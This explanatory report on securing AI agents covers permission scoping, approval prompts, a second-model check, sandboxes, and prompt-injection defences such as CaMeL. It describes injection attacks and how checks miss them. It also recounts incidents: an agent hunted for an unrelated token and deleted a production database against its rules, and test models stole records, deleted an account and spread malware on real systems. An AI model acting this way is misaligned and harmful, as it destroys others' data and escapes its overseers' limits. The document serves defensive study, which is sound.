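Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks in which some material the agent reads contains hostile instructions. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the share from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In these tests, the researchers had every proposed expansion approved, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the changes to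 the rules needed approval.

The main tests used GPT-4o, which was fairly easy to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 followed only 6.8 percent of the attacks without Progent and 0.5 percent with it, so Progent had less to prevent. Sharma and colleagues' later tests support the claim about task success. When a strong model wrote the rules, an agent completed 87.6 percent of tasks both with and without Progent. When a weaker model wrote them, completion fell to 82.5 percent. Fine-grained control can reduce completion much more than this, though. AC4A, another system they tested, cut it from 85.6 to 50.5 percent.

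### Approval prompts

An approval prompt leaves the decision to a person, who may know something that no rule covers, such as that a colleague still needs the old files. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network.

Permission prompts take up a lot of the user's attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93 percent of prompts, and by August Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to look harder at some requests than at others. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

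Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It missed only 6 of the 143 that people caught, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers had less reason to be careful than people protecting their own work, and Anthropic was making a case for its own product. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session fits the "approval fatigue" that the company noticed within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

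### Approval by a second model

The automatic check is part of Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), actions with little potential for harm run immediately, and a second model reviews the rest. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain hostile instructions.

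The second model first gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it blocks the call, it reviews the same material again with written reasoning. If that review also blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

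| Actions tested | Error | Quick step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases where Claude went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step makes the check tolerable to use, but it also causes the check to miss more dangerous actions. The estimate rests on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

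*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk wasn't. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the unsafe ones. Among the 160 actions that the second model reviewed, it missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the kind of task. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the check works well when a command is plainly dangerous and poorly when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, so today's error rates may be lower.

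Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

The check also aims to prevent harm and doesn't limit the agent to what its task needs. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, auto mode had a leakage of 0.30, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for four other systems. Auto mode reduced task completion by 3.4 percentage points, less than most of the others did.

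Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. The check uses some extra computing and adds a little time. Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

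### File and network limits

A sandbox limits what the agent's code can affect, no matter what command the model writes. Anthropic's documentation describes an optional sandbox for Claude Code. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so they also apply to any program the agent's code starts. By default, the code can read most files on the computer but can change only those in the project folder. A proxy outside the sandbox lets the code connect only to approved sites.

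The sandbox's file and network limits guard against different kinds of harm. Without the network limit, code that had read a private document could send it anywhere, and without the file limit, the code could damage files all over the computer.

Inside these boundaries, the agent can mostly work without asking, and the sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent. But someone has to choose the allowed folders and sites, and some programming tools need special settings or have to run outside the sandbox. The network rule is also fairly coarse. Anthropic found that approving a site amounts to granting every function the agent could use there, so adding one site to the list may allow many new actions.

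### Credentials that expire

An agent's reach also changes over time. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a password is less useful to a thief if it expires or works only a few times. The same applies to an agent's credentials. Suppose the sales report takes 10 minutes and its credential expires after an hour. Someone who steals the credential the next day can't use it, but if it were valid for a year, the thief could still get up to 200 pairs.

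Expiry doesn't prevent mistakes made while the credential still works. It also requires a service that issues new credentials, and a long job may fail if its credential runs out. Cancelling a credential early has a similar drawback. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that cutting someone off at once may badly disrupt their work, but letting them finish may be unsafe.

Expiry and narrow permissions work best together. Storing a credential in a vault makes it harder to steal but doesn't reduce what it permits. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that nobody can misuse a credential the system never issued, however capable the agent is.

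### Three products with different limits

Anthropic combines these limits differently in its three main agent products, partly because their users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is about to do.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can change | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session | Nothing |
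| Claude Code | The user's computer, with an optional sandbox | The project folder, when sandboxed | Shell commands, when asked |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has shared | Nothing |

When someone asks claude.ai to analyse a spreadsheet, the code runs on Anthropic's servers and can't access the user's computer. This is the safest arrangement for the user but also the most limited, because the code can't work directly on the user's files and the workspace disappears after the session.

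Claude Code needs access to the developer's files and programs to be useful. Anthropic first relied on approval prompts because a developer can usually tell what a shell command will do, and added a sandbox when people stopped reading the prompts closely.

Claude Cowork is for general office work, and most of its users can't be expected to read shell commands, so an approval prompt would protect them very little. Anthropic put the code in a virtual machine instead, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Users choose which folders to share and whether the agent can read them, change them, or change them without deleting anything. Their passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and each session gets a restricted token that can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

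Cowork's harness originally ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and left the code inside, much as it did in Managed Agents. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect its logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

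### Limiting the environment or improving the model

Anthropic advises limiting the environment first and then improving how the model behaves inside it. Its main argument is that improving the model's behavior only makes bad actions less likely, without ruling them out. In one benchmark of hostile instructions, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time, but attackers who could adapt and try 100 times succeeded in about 5 to 6 percent of cases.

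In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out a file of credentials. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so little distinguished them from a legitimate request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this.

There is also a good case for working on the model itself. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested three newer Claude models in a study that Anthropic commissioned. Even with no permission checks, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded. The attacks had been developed against an older model, so attacks designed for the new ones might do better. But if models keep improving at this rate, the work that strict limits leave unfinished may start to outweigh the harm they prevent. Limits can also be faulty. Anthropic found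 that established sandboxing software held up, but parts it had built itself failed. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's account (2026), complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them.

The evidence favours both narrowing the agent's credential and improving the model, because they prevent different errors. The sales agent has no use for 77 of its 80 pairs. A narrower credential would permanently remove those 77 with little effort, whereas a better model would only make the agent less likely to use them. The company has to rely on the model to use the other three correctly, because a wrong total, like a falsified report, can pass all of these limits.

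## Instructions that arrive through the tools

An email assistant has to read its user's mail and send messages, so its operator can't simply remove those permissions. A user might ask for a summary of the morning's unread mail, which includes a stranger's message containing a sentence that asks the assistant to forward the user's other mail to the stranger. If the assistant does this, it follows an instruction from someone who had no right to give it, even though every tool worked correctly and no call broke a rule.

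The brain and hands analogy makes it hard to foresee that a tool's output can contain instructions, because hands carry out the brain's orders and send back only sensations.

### One stream of text

After the assistant reads the inbox, the model's next input is one long sequence of tokens containing the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the messages. The user's request and the stranger's message are both in ordinary English. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from.

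Developers label the parts of the context and train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool's results. This helps a lot, but the labels are also tokens in the same input, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in a tool's results that it shouldn't.

A model also can't ignore every instruction in a tool result, because users often want it to follow some. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the requests in the AgentDojo benchmark by how much they leave to outside text. A request to change an address to 1234 Maple Street specifies everything. A request to pay the bill in a certain file requires the agent to get the amount and payee from the file, and a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets the web page determine even the actions. Delegating more to an agent makes it more useful, but also gives text written by strangers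 more influence over what it does. With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases when the request left the actions open, and in 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the two more precise types of request.

### The confused deputy

The underlying weakness is older than language models. It takes its name from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by the software architect Norm Hardy about a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the computing company Tymshare.

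Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the file for debugging output. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and the billing information was lost.

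Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and would have had none for the billing records.

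The email assistant is in much the same position. It has the user's authority over the mailbox, which the stranger lacks. When the assistant writes a call to forward the mail, the mail service checks the user's credential and accepts the call.

The assistant is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect. Tymshare's user could choose only which file the compiler wrote to, because the compiler's code was separate from the file name. A language model receives instructions and data in the same form, so a stranger may be able to choose the action as well as its target.

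Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this mixing, by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues described the indirect version, in which the attacker leaves text where an application will retrieve it and never talks to the model. They demonstrated such attacks on test applications they had built and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user tries to get round the model's rules, the user in these attacks is innocent and usually unaware of them.

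### Tool descriptions written by strangers

Whoever runs an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools, so text from outsiders can also enter the context before the agent has called any tool.

Suppose the user of the email assistant adds a calendar service from an unknown company. The description of its booking tool could be accurate but also contain an instruction to include recent mail in the tool's arguments. The company can't access the mailbox itself, but the assistant can, and if the model follows the instruction, it will send the company the mail in what looks like a normal booking. The user may never have read the description, and the server can supply a different one the next time the harness requests its list of tools.

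Tool descriptions are at least easier to control than mail. There are relatively few of them, and an operator can read each one, keep a copy and have the harness reject any that have changed, which nobody can do for an inbox.

A tool can deliver harmful instructions even when its own description is accurate. Willison describes a flaw involving GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public bug reports, read private repositories and publish proposed code changes. Anyone could file a bug report containing instructions, and an agent that followed them could copy private material into a public proposal.

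### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's advice to users is to avoid combining three things in one agent, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

The email assistant has all three. Removing its `send_email` tool may not be enough, because data can leave in many other ways. For example, if the assistant's summary includes a web image, the user's mail program requests the image from its address, which could contain text from a private message. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found attacks of this general type, and notes that the makers usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out. But a user who combines tools from several companies can recreate the problem, and none of those companies can fix it.

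Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and changes things or communicates externally. The third property is broader than Willison's, since it also covers actions such as deleting the user's mail. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision.

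Meta works through an email assistant much like this one:

| Properties kept | What changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Someone may have taken over a trusted sender's account |
| A and C | It has no access to real private data | Little, but it can't manage a real inbox |
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The person may approve a draft without reading it |

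The last row is the most practical for most people, but one of its two options is stronger than the other. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts found that people often approve things they shouldn't. A harness that accepts only recipients from the user's address book doesn't depend on anyone's attention, although the user has to add each new contact.

An agent can also switch between these configurations. The assistant could research a trip on the open web without access to the mailbox, then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to the mailbox. The harness must not restore that ability in the same session, because the context may still contain text from a hostile website.

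Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. It doesn't address ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions, and Meta concedes that some useful agents, such as those that work in the background, don't fit it well. An injected message can still distort the summary the user reads.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the mail arrives

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") in 2025. It addresses the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

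CaMeL builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern from 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how its parts fit together. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and so part of the harness, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planner never receives the content that the tools return.

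For the request to summarise the morning's mail, the plan could be:

```python
messages = get_unread_emails()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", messages)
show_user(summary)
```

The planner finishes writing this program before the interpreter fetches any mail, and the interpreter runs only the lines in the program. The stranger's sentence reaches only the quarantined model, so it may corrupt the summary but can't add a line that forwards mail.

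A fixed plan isn't enough when the plan itself includes sending something. Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the budget. His address is in his last email." The plan could be:

```python
email = get_last_email(sender_name="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
budget = get_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

If the stranger has sent a message under Bob's name, the quarantined model may return the stranger's address. The plan then runs unchanged and sends the budget to the wrong person. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges that the original Dual LLM pattern had this flaw. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another case where the injection can't add a call but gets the quarantined model to quote private notes in a reply that the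 plan then sends.

CaMeL's answer is to tag every value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are its "capabilities", though they work differently from Hardy's. In the budget example, they might be:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | An outside sender | The user and the sender |
| `address` | The quarantined model's answer, based on `email` | The user and the sender |
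| `budget` | The user's own files | The user, and Bob at his known address |

The interpreter tracks which values it computed from which others, so `address` can't become trustworthy by passing through the quarantined model. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that takes the call, its arguments and their tags and returns a decision. A policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient be a permitted reader of the attachment. The stranger isn't a permitted reader, so the interpreter refuses the call or prompts the user for approval. If the message really is from Bob and contains his known address, the interpreter sends the budget without prompting the user.

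CaMeL divides the analogy's brain between two models. One decides which tools to call but never sees what they return, while the other reads the returned data and cannot call tools.

### What CaMeL leaves open

The protection depends on the planner's input being trustworthy, and that input includes the tool descriptions, so the calendar company's dishonest description would go straight to the planner. The tags might still stop private mail from reaching the company, but only if someone had written a policy for its booking tool.

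Someone has to write and maintain these policies. Willison otherwise admires the design, but he doubts that ordinary users can do this and warns of approval fatigue. A policy can also block a call after the agent has done most of a long task. To avoid this, Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the plan against certain rules before any tool runs and sends it back to the planner for repair if it fails.

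Untrusted text can also affect which branch of a plan the interpreter follows. If the plan is to notify the user's manager about urgent messages and file the others, a stranger can make a message look urgent. The planner wrote both branches, so the stranger has added nothing to the plan but has still caused a notification.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an injected instruction, and another sent messages. Each ran CaMeL without policies on the data. The lead agent included the summary in the text of its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planner then added an email to an outside address. The researchers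 prevented this by having agents pass instructions and data separately, so that the receiving planner gets only the instructions.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. CaMeL reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, and the attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another in the way just described. With the separate channel for data, no attack succeeded.

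However, CaMeL substantially reduces the number of tasks agents complete. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, the completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The tests used no data policies, so these losses come mostly from having to plan ahead. Policies that block calls could increase them.

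Many of the failures occurred because the agent learned something partway through the task that called for a new step. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL can't unless the planner anticipated it. Carrying out the items on an online to-do list is an extreme case, since the planner would have to choose the actions before anyone had read the list.

Controlling a screen also requires much longer plans. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for computer tasks in one version of CaMeL averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

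Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing ten defences. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most.

CaMeL belongs to a wider move towards enforcing security outside the model, which *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces from 2024. Some newer systems concentrate on what leaves the system and let the model adjust its plan. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), the model receives a short summary of a private document and a reference number instead of the full text. Separate software approves an exact request, including the recipient, and the approval becomes invalid if the model then changes the recipient. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this reduced successful attacks from 31.5 to 0.6 percent, while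 completion of ordinary tasks fell from 70.1 to 60.8 percent.

*Kairos* (2026) reports a smaller drop in completed tasks. Its defence reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.0 to 2.7 percent with no loss of ordinary tasks. On a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the defence again had little effect on task completion when there was no attack, but during attacks the agent completed only 37.1 percent of the users' tasks, compared with 55.5 percent without the defence. So an attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to stop the agent from completing the user's task.

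### Injection rates in late 2026

The newest models follow injected instructions much less often than older ones, even without such a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues' results from October 2026, based on 949 attack cases per model, show how large the difference is:

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
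| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 already have successors, which may well do better. The very low rate in the Trajectory Labs study of three other recent Claude models supports this possibility.

A model can have a low attack success rate without being good at resisting attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8 percent of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, so it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, perhaps because the setting resembled a security test, and that caution may have lowered its rate.

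No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 949 cases, but the 95 percent confidence interval still runs up to 0.4 percent, or about 4 attacks in 1,000. That interval applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that in a large public competition, where people adapted their attacks, some attacks worked against every leading model included.

A defense that stops standard attacks can fail against ones that adapt to it. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every standard attack. But when an automated attacker could revise its text after learning which attempts had worked, 28.0 percent of attacks got past the filter on GPT-4o-mini. Attack success rates also depend on the tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and found that attacks succeeded in 1.9 percent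 of cases on AgentDojo but 9.0 percent on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks.

A stranger can also send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, Fable 5's rate of 1.5 percent would give a 78 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that resists one message will often resist similar ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, a rate of 0.1 percent would imply about a 10 percent chance over 100 independent attempts. Anthropic measured 5 to 6 percent, which is still high for an assistant that opens every message it receives.

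CaMeL instead guarantees that if the interpreter works correctly and the planner's inputs are trustworthy, no wording of the stranger's email can add a call to the plan, however many messages the stranger sends. The multi-agent attack showed that those conditions can fail, but engineers can look for such failures and fix them, whereas nobody can test every possible sentence.

Losing 13 points of completed tasks would probably be too much for a personal email assistant running on one of the newest models. Restricting recipients to the address book, and blocking images and links that could carry data out, would stop the stranger's request with much less loss of usefulness. The case for a fixed plan is stronger for an assistant that handles a law firm's confidential mail, because a single successful attack could expose a client's files.

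## What an agent's actions fall on

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker, by acting on the wrong thing. The law firm's assistant could send a confidential file to the wrong client because two clients have similar names. The analogy misleadingly implies that a model can identify its target as surely as a person can identify what they are holding, and that a model without tools can't affect anything.

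### Knowing a target through text

A model's only information about the things it acts on is in its context, where a file appears as a path, a customer as a number, and a company's database perhaps as a string such as `vol-7f3a`. The model can sometimes infer more from the surrounding text, such as a folder name or an earlier tool result, but that text may be old, incomplete or wrong.

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers writes the call `delete_volume("vol-7f3a")`, where a volume is a unit of storage. The call could have very different results:

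| What the volume holds | Other copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test data that a script can recreate | None needed | A few minutes' wait |
| Live customer records | One from last night | Some hours offline and a day's records lost |
| Live customer records | None | Permanent loss |

The harness receives the same text each time, so a check on the tool's name and arguments can't distinguish these cases unless it also looks up what the volume holds.

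People have a similar problem when they work through a screen. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted data from the company's live database server, mistaking it for the secondary one. So in this respect a model differs sharply from a person holding a cup, but much less from a person typing commands.

How much a mistake costs depends largely on whether someone can undo it. Let p be the chance that a deletion hits the wrong volume, and L the loss if the data is gone for good. With no way to undo it, the expected loss per deletion is pL. Now suppose the service keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Let q be the chance that someone notices the mistake in that time, and r the cost of restoring the data. The expected loss becomes

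p × [q × r + (1 − q) × L]

If p is 1 in 1,000, L is $200,000, r is $500 and q is 95 percent, the delay cuts the expected loss from $200 to about $10.50. Without the delay, the model's error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 19,000 to achieve the same reduction.

Most of this benefit depends on q, since a 48-hour delay is useless if nobody looks at the database for a week. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email that a stranger then reads. The most a harness can do there is hold the message for a while before sending it.

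### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how an agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent looked for a token that Railway would accept, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single request. Within nine seconds, it had deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using and its backups.

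Accounts of the incident differ on whose credential the agent used and how the agent got it. Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Cursor as Railway's own product, which would mean one company owned both the agent and the hosting service. In the report, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, calls the agent a "rogue customer AI" that someone had "granted" a token with full permissions.

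Cursor is a separate company's product. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also says the agent found the token stored on the user's machine. So the token belonged to PocketOS and Railway had issued it, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes anyone giving it to the agent for this task.

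They still disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make clear which to pick. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens limit where a token works, so in the reach calculation they remove targets but not operations. Only a separate login scheme for outside apps limits what a token can do. A token limited to staging would have saved the database. But Crane's token was for managing domains, presumably including the live service's, and a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

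When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume. This is weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with the real cause. But the explanation is consistent with the deletion request, which identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and didn't name an environment. The agent's instructions prohibited guessing, and also prohibited irreversible commands in Git, a program for managing code, unless the user asked for them. They apparently included no equivalent rule for databases.

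Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same request through Railway's programming interface, the deletion took effect immediately, with no such window. Railway designed the interface for scripts, which do the same thing every time, but an agent's choices are less predictable.

Crane thought the backups were gone too. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars from rental companies that had no record of the bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and started to rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

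Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site. Only Railway could reverse the deletion, and PocketOS didn't know that it could. Once Cooper and Crane were in touch, Railway restored the data in about 30 minutes, according to Leib. By then the rental companies had spent a Saturday working without their records.

Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. These delays are a better remedy than telling agents to be careful, because they protect against mistaken deletions by any agent, script or employee with a token.

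Abdelwahab also claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's MCP server because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because a model can give the wrong identifier to any tool that can delete things, and an agent with a shell and a stored token doesn't have to use the MCP server.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. Another suggestion, typing the volume's name, would be a poor barrier because a model can do that as easily as a person can. But a confirmation step could still help by putting the missing fact into the model's context. A service could answer the first delete request with a description, perhaps "This volume holds the production database and received data four seconds ago", and delete the volume only after a second request. The model might still send the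 second request, but it would have more information than the volume's identifier.

### Real organisations in a simulated exercise

A clear description of the target doesn't always determine what an agent's actions affect, as a group of failed security tests showed in 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests.

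Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, across three incidents, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. That is about 1 run in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often a model that reaches a real system will attack it.

In each test, the model had to find a piece of text hidden on a fictional company's computers. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to clarify that the models didn't have to "escape" from anything. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, because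 the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

The models' task was to break into a computer, so whether an action was acceptable depended entirely on the target. Their instructions contained a false statement about the targets they could reach.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real, but was part of the exercise | Continued in every run |
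| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The internet it had reached was a simulation | Continued until the session ended |
| An internal research model (one run) | At first, that the internet was a replica; later, that one target was a real company | Stopped attacking that company |

Opus 4.7 couldn't find the hidden text at the fictional company, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. In its written reasoning, it described the site and its users as real, but it still took user records and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user's account.

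Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site where programmers share code, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When outside security scanners picked up the software, Mythos 5 thought they were scripted parts of the exercise.

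The test environment automatically shut down the machine the research model was targeting. The model then ran a long series of checks on whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was not, and broke into a real company's systems. Much later, it recognised the company's name, declared the company outside the exercise, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to mistakes about the environment, saying the models had acted on false information they had been given. Anthropic considered this closer to a failure of the harness and operations than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend.

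In September, Anthropic revised that explanation, writing that the explanation had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The company had since rerun parts of the sessions with edited evidence and compared the results. It now attributed the incidents in part to the models' biased reasoning, which favoured whatever interpretation of the evidence let the task continue, and to their recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish it.

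The strongest evidence for biased reasoning comes from a test in which the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read them that way in about 1 percent of its steps. So the text mostly contained the information about the target, and the model could interpret it correctly, but not after it had spent hours treating the internet as fake.

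Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs of a real system raised how often it mentioned that the target might be real, from about 11 to 88 percent of reruns. It went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns with or without those signs. Only a flat statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of those reruns.

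Opus 4.7 had a different problem, since it already described the company as real. Further proof made almost no difference. The model acted against the company in 69 percent of reruns without the proof and 67 percent with it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and in most of those cases the model only read information. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had lacked information about what was permitted, and it had hardly looked for any.

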